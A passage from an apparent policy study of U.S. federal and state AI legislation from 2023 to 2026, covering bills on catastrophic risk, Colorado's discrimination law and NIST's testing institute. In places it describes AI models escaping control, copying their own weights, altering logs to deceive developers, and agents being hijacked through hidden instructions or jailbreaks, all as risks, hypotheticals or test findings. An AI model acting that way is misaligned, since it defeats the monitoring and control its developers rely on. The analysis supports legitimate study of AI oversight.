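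The count measures what a document mentions, not what it requires. The researchers found that the EU's AI Act attaches mandatory requirements to only seven of the 23 categories in the European rules, and they describe the American order as largely voluntary. They also left out AI companies' policies on testing for dangerous capabilities before release. OpenAI and Anthropic discuss models acting on their own in those policies, so the taxonomy is a poor guide to how seriously anyone took loss of control.

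Republicans objected to applying the Defense Production Act, a wartime production law, to software, and the party promised in its 2024 platform to repeal the order. The Commerce Department proposed a rule in September 2024 to make the reports quarterly but never completed it. Trump rescinded the order on January 20, 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. The Act remained in force, but the duty to report on self-replication and the other tests came from the order and ended with it.

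### Four threats in April 2024, five in December

In April 2024, Senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran (Republicans), Jack Reed (Democrat) and Angus King (an independent who sits with the Democrats) proposed a much narrower law. In the U.S. Senate letter (2024) setting out their framework, they acknowledged that experts had warned of disinformation, fraud, bias, lost privacy, election interference and lost jobs, but they limited the proposal to biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. They intended it to be "in addition to, not at the exclusion of" bills on other risks.

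Romney, Reed, Moran and King, joined by Democrat Maggie Hassan, introduced a bill based on the framework on December 19, 2024. The *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (S.5616) kept the framework's narrow scope but weakened its controls.

| | April framework | December bill |
|---|---|---|
| Threats | Biological, chemical, cyber, nuclear | The same, plus radiological |
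| Overseer | An interagency body, Commerce, Energy or a new agency | A new office in Commerce |
| Before training | Developer notifies the overseer | No notice, but developer must follow standards for testing and cybersecurity |
| Before release | Developer needs a license, which may limit who can use the model | Developer tests the model and sends in the results; the office may review and ban it |
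| Sellers of chips and computing | Vet customers and report large purchases | Vet foreign customers and report on doing so |

The bill would have given the Artificial Intelligence Safety Review Office $50 million and a Senate-confirmed head, who had to have a background in national security. It would have required the office's staff to have expertise in AI, biotechnology, cybersecurity and physics, and eight agencies, including the National Security Agency and the National Nuclear Security Administration, to lend the office at least one employee each. The bill mentions NIST's new AI Safety Institute only as a possible source of advice.

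A model was covered if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, it was either general-purpose or designed for work in fields such as biology, chemistry or cybersecurity, and users in the United States could access it. Its developer would run an evaluation designed by the office. The evaluation had to compare the model with a baseline, defined as a person's ability to create one of the five threats without such a model.

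Suppose that, in a test, 5 of 100 volunteers could find a serious flaw in a power company's software without the model, and 30 of 100 could with it. The office would have to decide whether the developer's safeguards adequately addressed the increase. The bill sets no limit on the increase and leaves the office to write a scoring guide.

The office could then open a review of up to 90 days and prohibit release if the developer had not sufficiently reduced the risk. The developer could ask for another review or appeal to the Secretary of Commerce. Anyone who knowingly released a prohibited model faced up to ten years in prison, and other violations could bring fines of $1 million a day. These penalties are far heavier than those in any of the bias bills, and they apply to far fewer products.

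### Whether the bill covers loss of control

The bill does not mention loss of control, and two of its clauses rule out mandatory testing for it. One forbids the office to require evaluations for risks other than the five, and the other limits the required red-teaming to methods for reducing those five risks.

The bill's definition of red-teaming closely follows the one in Biden's order but is narrower. The order's definition mentions "harmful or discriminatory outputs" and "unforeseen or undesirable system behaviors". The drafters removed "discriminatory", kept the undesirable behaviors, and required all of this to relate to chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or cyber risks. If a model lied to its testers, that would be undesirable behavior, but the office could require testing for it only if the lying bore on one of those risks.

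The bill's cyber evaluation would measure how much a model helps an attacker, because the baseline is a person's ability to attack without the model. It would show that a model could break into a network, but not whether it would try to do so uninstructed. That limit would remain even though the bill does not define "cyber" and a lawyer for the office might have argued that the word covers a model breaking out of its developer's network.

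The review also covered a model only if the company sought to deploy it, which the bill defined as giving access to it outside the developer's custody. A company could have used a dangerous model internally for months without review. The remaining opening was the office's duty to study "unforeseen challenges and new risks" and report to Congress, first within three years and then every two years. The office could have recommended new powers in such a report, but could not have used them until Congress passed another law.

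Some supporters described the bill as broader than it was. In *Senators Intro Bipartisan AI Bill to Mitigate Existential Risks*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, MacKenzie presented it as a safeguard against "misuse and misalignment". Misalignment means AI whose goals depart from its developers' intentions, and the bill covers only misuse. The Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Applauds the Romney-Led, Bipartisan Bill to Address Catastrophic AI Risks* (2024) described it more accurately, as a way to prevent threats from weapons of mass destruction.

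### Why the sponsors narrowed extreme risk to weapons

The April letter does not mention loss of control, and its evidence suggests a reason. The senators could cite warnings from the Defense, State and Homeland Security departments, the FBI director, the intelligence agencies and a national laboratory that AI might help people build weapons or attack computers. At a September 2023 hearing of a subcommittee that Hassan chaired, with Romney as its senior Republican, a witness testified that the government might lack the authority to respond. No agency had comparable responsibility for AI systems that escape control, whereas the government already had specialists in pathogens and warheads who could staff a new office.

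The evidence for the weapons threat was mixed. The senators cited studies in which language models gave useful help with biology or instructions for a dirty bomb, but they conceded that a determined person could find much of the information online. They worried that a model would collect it in one place for people without expertise. Experts could at least measure that effect by comparing people with and without the model, but nobody had an equally direct test for whether a model would resist its developers.

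National security was also the framing most likely to attract votes. Reed chaired the Armed Services Committee, which had written much of the AI law Congress had passed. In the Office of Senator Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, Romney said the aim was to stop "foreign adversaries and bad actors" from misusing AI, and Moran spoke of keeping a competitive edge over adversaries. The Office of Senator Hassan's December announcement, *Romney, Reed, Moran, King, Hassan Introduce Legislation to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, again emphasized national security. The bill's title referred to American dominance, although the bill would let an official ban American products.

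Many people in Congress and industry also doubted that AI could escape control. Montgomery told one of Schumer's forums that AI was not an existential risk, according to Roll Call, and IBM lobbied against licensing. Romney seems to have been less skeptical than the bill suggests, since he spoke of risks to "our humanity at large" in April and of "existential" consequences in June. The sponsors probably kept the bill narrow to improve its chances of passing. Romney predicted in June that Congress, moving "as slow as molasses" in an election year, would not enact the proposal in 2024. The Senate sent S.5616 to its Commerce Committee fifteen days before the Congress ended, the bill died there, and Romney retired.

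### Critics on both sides

Some researchers and civil rights advocates thought extreme risk was the wrong subject. In March 2023 Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender and two colleagues, who had written an influential critique of large language models, argued that talk of hypothetical catastrophe distracts from harm companies are already doing, such as exploiting workers and taking people's data. The sponsorship of AI bills in these years fits their argument. A bill with prison terms for releasing a forbidden model had five sponsors from both parties, while the Algorithmic Accountability Act, which asked companies to check for bias, had only Democrats.

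S.5616, the Romney bill, probably did little to hurt the bias bills. They had stalled before anyone in Congress proposed licensing AI models, and the usual party and committee obstacles are enough to explain their failure. S.5616 also had no preemption clause, so it left state discrimination laws alone. If it did hurt the bias bills, it did so by drawing attention away from them. Senators can hold only so many hearings, and an audience that has just heard about engineered plagues may find a biased tenant-screening program minor.

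IBM executives objected on different grounds, arguing that openly published models are safer because many outside developers can look for flaws, and that courts should make companies pay for the harm they cause. Liability works best when there is a victim who can sue and a company that can afford the damages. It is a weak answer to an attack that could kill thousands, since the damages could exceed the company's worth. Scharre, quoted by Roll Call, objected that waiting for concrete harm would almost certainly mean regulating too late.

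The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI (2024), a nonprofit that has long warned of human extinction from AI, welcomed the April framework but told Romney's office that it covered only half of the danger. Its example of the other half was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened users in 2023 although Microsoft had not intended it to. The harm was minor, but MIRI expected the same failure to become much more serious as models gained the ability to act without supervision, even if their users were well-meaning and well informed.

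MIRI mainly asked for mandatory tests of "model autonomy", such as whether a model would launch a cyberattack to obtain resources, copy its own weights elsewhere or manipulate its operators. It wanted the tests during training as well as before release, because a model can cause problems while still inside the laboratory. It also wanted outside audits, and security designed to prevent models from escaping as well as being stolen. The December bill included none of the autonomy requirements.

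MIRI admitted the main difficulty, which was that nobody knew how to reliably measure everything a model could do. An autonomy test has to establish this, while a misuse test has to find out what a person can get a model to do. MIRI considered this a reason to start research early. A senator could just as reasonably have concluded that Congress should not send people to prison based on tests that did not exist. The argument for including loss of control was stronger for milder duties, such as reporting and study, than for a ban on release. Biden's order had already required companies to report on self-replication without making them pass a test.

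MIRI also warned about the compute threshold. It estimated that the computation needed for a given level of ability halved about every eight months. After two years, a model as capable as one at the threshold would need only about an eighth as much computation and would fall outside the law. MIRI wanted the regulator to be able to change the threshold directly. Under S.5616, the Secretary of Commerce would only recommend changes to Congress, at least every two years and on the basis of the same five threats.

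### The House task force report

Two days before the senators introduced S.5616, a bipartisan House task force published its view of what Congress should do. Its co-chairs were Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lieu, who had signed the extinction statement. The report has 66 findings and 89 recommendations in 15 chapters (Iyer and Hendrix, 2024, *Reactions to the Bipartisan US House AI Task Force Report*). It has chapters on civil rights, privacy, national security, health care, farming and small business, but none on extreme risk or loss of control.

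The task force preferred to legislate in steps and rely on each industry's existing regulators, which left little room for a new office with power over every frontier model. It found limited evidence for restricting openly published models. When it asked Congress to be more active on dangerous AI, it again focused on the government's own weapons. The Washington Times (2024) reported that the task force called for "robust oversight" of the Pentagon's policies on autonomous weapons, led by the House Armed Services Committee. Lieu and Representative Sara Jacobs had already sought a requirement in the fiscal 2025 defense bill that a human take part in any decision to launch a nuclear weapon.

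On preemption, the task force recommended studying how federal and state AI laws fit together. Eighteen months later, Obernolte and Trahan published their draft for a three-year preemption.

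## State laws on discrimination and catastrophic risk, 2024 to 2026

In December 2024, when the House task force proposed studying how federal and state AI laws fit together, the states were well ahead of Congress. Colorado had enacted a ban on algorithmic discrimination, and California's legislature had passed a bill on catastrophic risk, which the governor vetoed. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on catastrophic risk that use nearly the same definitions, but Colorado repealed its ban in May 2026, weeks before it was due to take effect.

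### Colorado's duty to prevent discrimination

Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado Artificial Intelligence Act in May 2024. It applied to "high-risk" systems, meaning those that made, or were a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision" about a person's schooling, job, loan, housing, insurance, health care, legal services or essential government services. Developers and deployers (the businesses that use a system) had to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, which the act defined as any unlawful difference in treatment or impact that disfavored people because of race, sex, age, disability or another protected trait.

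If a large property manager had screened tenants with another firm's software, that firm would have had to tell the manager what kinds of data it had trained the software on, the software's known limits and how it had tested for discrimination. The manager would have had to run a risk management program and assess the software's impact every year. It would also have had to tell applicants about the software, explain rejections, let people correct wrong data and, where feasible, let them appeal to a human. Either company would have had 90 days to notify the attorney general after discovering that the software had discriminated.

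A company that followed these steps was legally presumed to have taken reasonable care. Only the attorney general could sue, and he or she could try to rebut that presumption. Colorado's act went further than the federal Algorithmic Accountability Act by making companies responsible for preventing discrimination.

### Delay and repeal

Colorado's legislature first set the act to take effect in February 2026, then postponed it to June 30, as Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* (2026) recounts. In April the AI developer xAI sued to block the act. On May 14 Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so the 2024 act never took effect. Colorado's experience is evidence about the politics of such a duty, but not about whether the duty would have reduced discrimination or what it would have cost.

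The law firm Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) attributes the repeal to worries about overregulation, reinforced by the Trump administration's campaign against state AI laws and the European Union's decision to delay parts of its own AI Act. A bipartisan committee recommended the changes. Federal pressure alone probably did not cause the repeal. According to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*, Colorado lawmakers had been trying to revise the act ever since Governor Polis signed it. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* notes that Polis had publicly supported a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation.

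Colorado's new law covers "automated decision-making technology" that materially influences a consequential decision. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the law drops the affirmative duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination and the required impact assessments. A property manager who uses such software to screen applicants would still have to tell them about it, keep records, let rejected applicants correct their data and, in some cases, offer a human review.

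The threat in the 2024 act was a program that treats groups unequally, while in its successor it is a decision that a person cannot understand or contest. Human review may catch a mistake in one applicant's file, but a reviewer who sees one file at a time cannot notice that the program rejects one group twice as often as another. Discrimination remains illegal under older statutes. EPIC also objects that the new law exempts many of the industries most likely to use such tools and gives individuals no right to sue.

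The replacement is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, but its details were still unsettled in late 2026. The attorney general's office issued interim draft rules on October 6 and held a hearing on October 26. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) asked for at least twelve months between the final rules and the first obligations. The office had offered only to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted, and Crenshaw objected that this statement does not bind future enforcement. Mills (2026) reports in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* that the xAI lawsuit over the repealed act had suspended enforcement.

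### SB 1047 and the veto

California's first attempt at a law on catastrophic risk was far more demanding than anything Colorado tried, but covered far fewer companies. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), introduced by State Senator Scott Wiener, applied to models whose training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million, and to some expensive modified versions of them.

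Before training such a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, write a safety and security protocol, and build a way to shut it down completely. The developer could not have released the model, or used it for much beyond testing, if there was an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". From 2026 it would have had to hire an outside auditor every year. Companies that rent out large computing clusters would have had to find out whether customers meant to train a covered model. A new Board of Frontier Models would have approved updates to the thresholds.

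Critical harm meant one of four things:

- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure;
- the same scale of harm from a model that acts with limited human oversight and does something that would be a serious crime if a person did it;
- other grave harms of comparable severity.

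The bill covered much of the idea of "loss of control", though these definitions did not use the phrase. Developers would have had to report incidents that raised the risk of critical harm, including a model "autonomously engaging in behavior other than at the request of a user" and the "escape" of a model's weights. The shutdown requirement addressed the same danger. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047*, explicitly mentioned the loss of control of autonomous systems.

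Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) rejected the arguments that there was no problem to solve and that California should leave the problem to Washington. He objected mainly to using a model's size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored where a system was used and would have applied strict standards to the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used the model for critical decisions or with sensitive data.

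The objection about size is serious for weapons. President Biden's order had set a much lower threshold for biological models, and SB 1047 had no such provision. The objection about context is weaker. It resembles IBM's 2023 argument against licensing and has the same limit, since a model that can copy itself out of its developer's computers may do damage before anyone deploys it.

Newsom asked instead for rules based on "empirical evidence and science", and appointed a group of researchers to advise on them.

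### How SB 53 answered the veto

The governor's group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. Its guiding principle was "trust but verify", under which companies would disclose how they manage risk and outsiders could check those disclosures. Wiener rewrote SB 53 along these lines, and Newsom signed it on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto. The law took effect on January 1, 2026.

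SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, and to follow it. They must also publish a report with each new model, tell the state about serious incidents, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. The law protects employees who work on these risks if they report a danger to the authorities. It does not ban the release of dangerous models or require a shutdown capability or audits, and it places no duties on cloud companies.

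SB 53 gives Newsom the evidence his veto message called for but only partly addresses its complaint about size. The law's text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), keeps the threshold of 10²⁶ operations. It drops the training cost test but reserves the heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which focuses the law even more on big companies. The legislature conceded in its findings that models from smaller companies may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and that another law may then be needed. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, beginning by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definitions, but only the legislature can change them.

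An earlier draft would have required the attorney general to report to the legislature if smaller developers became dangerous. Lawmakers dropped that clause, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), from the think tank CSIS. They also added and then removed a requirement for outside evaluation. Newsom probably accepted the bill more because of its lighter duties than because of any new way of choosing which models to cover.

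### One definition in three states

SB 53 defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or acts without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

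The last of these explicitly includes loss of control in the statute, a risk that S.5616, the Romney bill of 2024, had excluded. The act also requires large developers to assess the risk that a model used inside the company will evade oversight, which S.5616 did not cover.

As passed by the legislature in June 2025, New York's RAISE Act set the threshold for "critical harm" at 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. It also covered models made by distillation, a way of training a cheaper model on a stronger one's outputs. Governor Kathy Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace all of it with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, agreed on a version that replaced much of the original text with California's. Hochul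 signed the act in December 2025 and the amendments in March 2026. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Its definitions closely follow those in the California and New York laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), but it requires annual outside audits.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act, as amended | Illinois SB 315 |
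|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale of harm | Mass casualties or $500 million | More than 50 people or $1 billion | As in California | As in California |
| Loss of control | Covered through autonomous crimes and escaped weights | Named as a route to catastrophe | As in California | As in California |
| Model that deceives its developer | No separate rule | Reportable if it raises catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California |
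| Who has the heaviest duties | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations and $100 million | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | As in California | As in California |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Outside audit | Every year | Optional | Optional | Every year |

All three enacted laws shorten the deadline to 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. California's maximum fine is $1 million per violation. In New York and Illinois, the maximum rises to $3 million for repeat violations.

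In all three, a "frontier developer" is any company that trains a model above the compute threshold, and a "large frontier developer" also exceeds the revenue test. California requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but the section on fines covers only large ones. A start-up that trained a model above the threshold could therefore ignore the reporting duty without facing those fines.

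### What counts as an incident

California law defines a "critical safety incident" as any of four events: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that results in death or injury; harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialized; loss of control that causes death or injury; or a model's use of deception to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring. The New York State Senate's text of the amended New York act repeats the list almost word for word.

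The deception clause is the most unusual part because it applies even if nobody is hurt. The deception must materially increase catastrophic risk and happen outside a test designed to provoke it, so a laboratory does not have to report every experiment in which researchers try to make a model lie. A model that altered its activity logs during ordinary work to hide that it had copied its own weights would probably qualify. The developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased.

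The other three events require actual harm. Suppose a model breaks out of its test environment, enters a hospital chain's network and copies its patient records, at a cost of $20 million. If nobody is injured, the escape is not a reportable loss of control, and the damage is far below the $1 billion threshold for a catastrophe. California's law would require a report only if the model had also deceived its developer in a way that raised catastrophic risk.

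This weakens a law intended to produce evidence. Near misses are usually the most useful incidents to study because they reveal a failure before it kills anyone. SB 1047 would have included many more of them, since its definition covered any listed event that demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm.

### The first year of SB 53

By late 2026, models had found and exploited previously unknown software flaws and had broken into outside databases. Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) cite these events in *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, as evidence that risks which were hypothetical when SB 53 passed have become real. They present the law as a way out of a dilemma in which a government that acts too early may entrench bad rules and one that waits may act too late. They also think California must ensure that the government gets enough information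 about serious incidents. The law's narrow definition of an incident is one reason for concern, because a break-in that injures nobody may never be reported to the state.

The study is mainly a guide to decisions that California has yet to make, such as which companies the law should cover, how detailed the published frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. It also calls for a stronger supply of independent evaluators and a response to the prospect of AI that fully automates AI research. Several contributors are close to the subject, which makes them well informed but not detached judges of the approach. One had moved to the California office that receives the incident reports, and another, who had helped lead Newsom's expert group, had moved to Anthropic.

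There were no official figures on incidents in the first year. The Office of Emergency Services does not have to publish its first anonymized summary until January 1, 2027. The individual reports are exempt from public records requests. Outsiders can read the companies' frameworks and model reports but cannot compare them with what the companies told the state.

Critics on opposite sides had predicted such problems. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) argued that the state had no systematic way to check whether companies kept their commitments and would have to rely on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* praised the law's limited scope but raised the concern that quarterly risk summaries would become paperwork that nobody analyzed.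 The law lets a developer propose another reasonable schedule, which may reduce the paperwork without improving its review.

Illinois's audits address verification more directly. A developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). But many of the Illinois duties begin only in 2028, as Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes, so the audits will provide no evidence for some time.

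### The December 2025 order

In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026). On December 11, President Trump issued an executive order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*.

The order created a task force in the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and threatened to withhold some federal money, including broadband funds, from states with "onerous" ones. It also told the Commerce Department to list the laws it objected to, including any that make models alter "truthful outputs" or compel companies to disclose information in ways that violate the Constitution. The clause on outputs fits the administration's complaint about Colorado, the only state whose law the order names. The clause on disclosure could apply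 to SB 53 and the RAISE Act, which consist largely of disclosure requirements.

The order's claim that Colorado's ban might force models to give false results was overstated. The act covered only unlawful differences in treatment or impact, and it required reasonable care rather than equal results.

The order also directed White House advisers to draft a federal law that would displace conflicting state laws, except those on child safety, computing and data center infrastructure, and states' own purchase and use of AI. It made no exception for laws on discrimination or catastrophic risk. The exceptions apply only to the proposed federal law, so the task force can still sue over a state's child safety law. An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the administration still needed a court or Congress to do it.

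Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days after Trump signed the order, and Colorado repealed its act five months after the order. The administration kept using Colorado as its example after the repeal. Sequeira (2026) reported in *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* that a proposal the administration published in July 2026, two months after the repeal, cited the state's ban on algorithmic discrimination.

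SB 53's drafters prepared for federal action by letting California's Office of Emergency Services accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's if the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent. The federal drafts of 2026 borrowed many of the state definitions.

### Why the laws on catastrophic risk lasted

Migineishvili and colleagues compared 18 state AI committee reports with the AI Risk Repository, a catalog of risks drawn from 65 documents, most of them academic.

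| Risk | Research documents that mention it | State committee reports that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Unequal performance across groups | 17% | 50% |
| Unfair discrimination and misrepresentation | 63% | 61% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 57% | 16% |
| AI pursuing its own goals against human ones | 48% | 0% |

The researchers acknowledge that the comparison is uneven, because the repository's sources exist to list risks, while some committee reports are only five pages long. That could explain why the committees mention fewer dangers overall, but it cannot explain why they mention unequal performance three times as often as the research does. The committees' concerns resemble those in Colorado's 2024 act, but the laws that lasted deal with dangers that few or none of the committees raised.

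The ideas in SB 53 came from Wiener's earlier bill, Newsom's expert group and the developers' own practices, not from California's report in the study, which dates from 2023 and concerns generative AI. The legislature found that the major developers had already adopted frameworks voluntarily. CSIS observes that the most demanding state bills on frontier models failed, while those that mirrored industry practice passed, and that many of the same experts, advocacy groups and companies worked on several of the bills.

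The number of businesses affected probably mattered as much. By May 2026 the research group Epoch AI was tracking only three models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, according to CSIS, though the real number is likely higher because developers seldom publish their figures. SB 53 required a few wealthy companies to write down and follow what most of them were already doing. Colorado's act would have imposed new work on employers, lenders, landlords, insurers and hospitals across the state, many of which had never tested their software for bias.

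If that explanation is right, laws on catastrophic risk should meet stronger resistance once they demand more than current practice. A bill that State Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in New York in May 2026 may test this. Under the bill, a state office would set minimum standards for developers' frameworks to prevent unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk (New York State Senate, 2026). Developers could no longer decide for themselves how much protection was enough.

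## The federal testing institute and the turn to foreign adversaries, 2023 to 2025

While California and New York were writing catastrophic risk into law, Congress had not passed a law establishing the federal unit that tests the most advanced AI models. The Biden administration created the unit inside NIST in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and rewrote its aims, without needing approval from Congress. Two 2024 bills would have set the institute's name and purpose in law, but neither reached a floor vote.

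### The institute's first aims

The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) said the institute would lead the government's work on "AI safety and trust", particularly by evaluating the most advanced models. It would also help develop standards for safety, security and testing, write standards for authenticating AI-made content, and provide places for researchers to study emerging risks and address known harms. Akin's *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023) also lists reducing algorithmic discrimination and protecting privacy as tasks. The institute's first aims therefore covered bias as well as accidents and misuse. Other governments appeared only as partners, beginning with Britain, which was setting up a similar institute.

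By autumn 2024 the institute had a research consortium of about 280 members and agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that let it test models before release. The companies took part voluntarily, and the institute could not block a release.

In January 2025 Trump revoked Biden's AI order, which the institute had been created to help carry out, but NIST could still study AI under the 2020 act. The institute's work changed before it was renamed. In March 2025 NIST sent consortium members a revised agreement that no longer listed AI safety or AI fairness among the skills it wanted, and that asked them to help reduce "ideological bias".

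### What changed in June 2025

Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced the new name on June 3, 2025. According to MeriTalk, he complained that officials had long used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation. The center's NIST web page, *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, now uses a third name and replaces "AI" with "SI", but still lists the center's 2025 aims.

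| | November 2023 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Main role | Lead the government's work on AI safety and trust | Be industry's main contact in government for testing and research |
| Systems to evaluate | The most advanced models, with no country named | American and adversary systems |
| Dangers named | Emerging risks, known harms, undetected AI-made content; also discrimination and loss of privacy, in Akin's summary | Cyberattack, biological and chemical weapons, hidden backdoors, "malign foreign influence" |
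| Competition | Not an aim | Assess the spread of foreign AI and the state of international competition |
| Partners | Universities, companies, civil society, allied institutes | Developers, evaluators, defense, energy, homeland security and intelligence agencies |
| Work abroad | Align with similar institutes in allied countries | Oppose "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology and secure American dominance of standards |

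The list of 2025 aims mostly concerns security and never uses the word "safety". It also no longer includes discrimination, privacy or the labeling of AI-made content. Bias came back in a different sense. NIST's December 2025 recruiting page, *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, lists "measuring foreign political bias in models" among the center's projects.

Under its new aims, the center is to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. These are only examples, so the center could study loss of control if somebody demonstrated it, but it is not instructed to look for that risk. NIST had set a similar limit under Biden when it left "speculative risks" out of its generative AI profile in July 2024.

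The center remained part of NIST, as NIST (2025) told its advisory committee a week after the announcement. It still depended on voluntary agreements, and leading companies continued to give it models to test before release. OpenAI reported in September 2025 that CAISI had found two previously unknown flaws in its ChatGPT Agent, which together could have let an attacker take over a user's session. The center also continued the institute's research on agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or web page that an AI agent will read. Other parts of NIST kept some of the subjects the center dropped. In a slide, NIST (2026) assigns the measurement of trustworthiness to the Information Technology Laboratory, which maintains the risk framework, and the evaluation of American and adversary systems to CAISI.

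Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvão (2025) called the renaming a pivot from long-term risk and public accountability to innovation, speed and competitiveness. MacKenzie, in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, called it "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". MacKenzie's group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, had supported putting the institute into law and had reason to stress that it had survived. MacKenzie was largely right about tests of weapons and hacking, but Carvão's reading fits the two texts better on bias, the labeling of content, and relations with other countries.

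### An evaluation from 2024 beside one from 2025

The institute's first full public evaluation was of an American model, a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet. *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, by US AISI and UK AISI, describes the tests that American and British testers ran in the autumn of 2024. On September 30, 2025, NIST's CAISI published *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, about a Chinese developer whose models anyone can download.

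| | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, November 2024 | DeepSeek, September 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Models tested | One American model, before release | Three Chinese models, already public |
| Compared with | The previous Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o | OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4 |
| Subjects | Biology, hacking, software and AI development, safeguards | Performance, cost, hijacking, safeguards, Communist Party narratives, adoption |
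| Hacking | Solved 32.5% of 40 public challenges, against 35% for the best comparison model | Best American model solved over 20% more software and hacking tasks |
| Resistance to jailbreaks | Publicly known jailbreaks worked in most cases | DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of malicious requests, against 8% for American models |
| Publication | Results to Anthropic before release, public summary four weeks after it | Public summary with a statement by Lutnick |

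A jailbreak is a prompt written to make a model answer requests it should refuse. The two sets of jailbreak results come from different methods, so they cannot show how much American safeguards improved between the two tests.

The 2024 testers looked for things the new Claude could do that earlier models could not. In biology, it matched earlier models on multiple-choice questions and usually scored well below human experts, but it sometimes beat the experts when it had specialized software. The American testers also had it improve other machine learning models, on a scale where 100 percent was the best improvement people had achieved. It averaged 57 percent, and the best comparison model averaged 48 percent. This test was the most relevant to loss of control, because AI that speeds up AI development may advance faster than people can oversee it, though the institutes presented it as a measure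 of usefulness to engineers. The December 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's o1 again covered biology, hacking and AI development.

The testers called their results preliminary and warned that small differences could be noise. The gap between 32.5 and 35 percent, for example, is one challenge out of forty.

In its evaluation of DeepSeek, CAISI mostly tested whether Chinese models were worse than American ones. Of its 19 sets of tests, 13 measured performance. CAISI found that agents running on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times as likely to obey hijackers as those running on leading American models. In a simulation, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails and stole passwords. DeepSeek's models also repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. One American model, which Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over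 DeepSeek* (2025) identifies as GPT-5-mini, cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek for similar performance. Lutnick concluded that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted".

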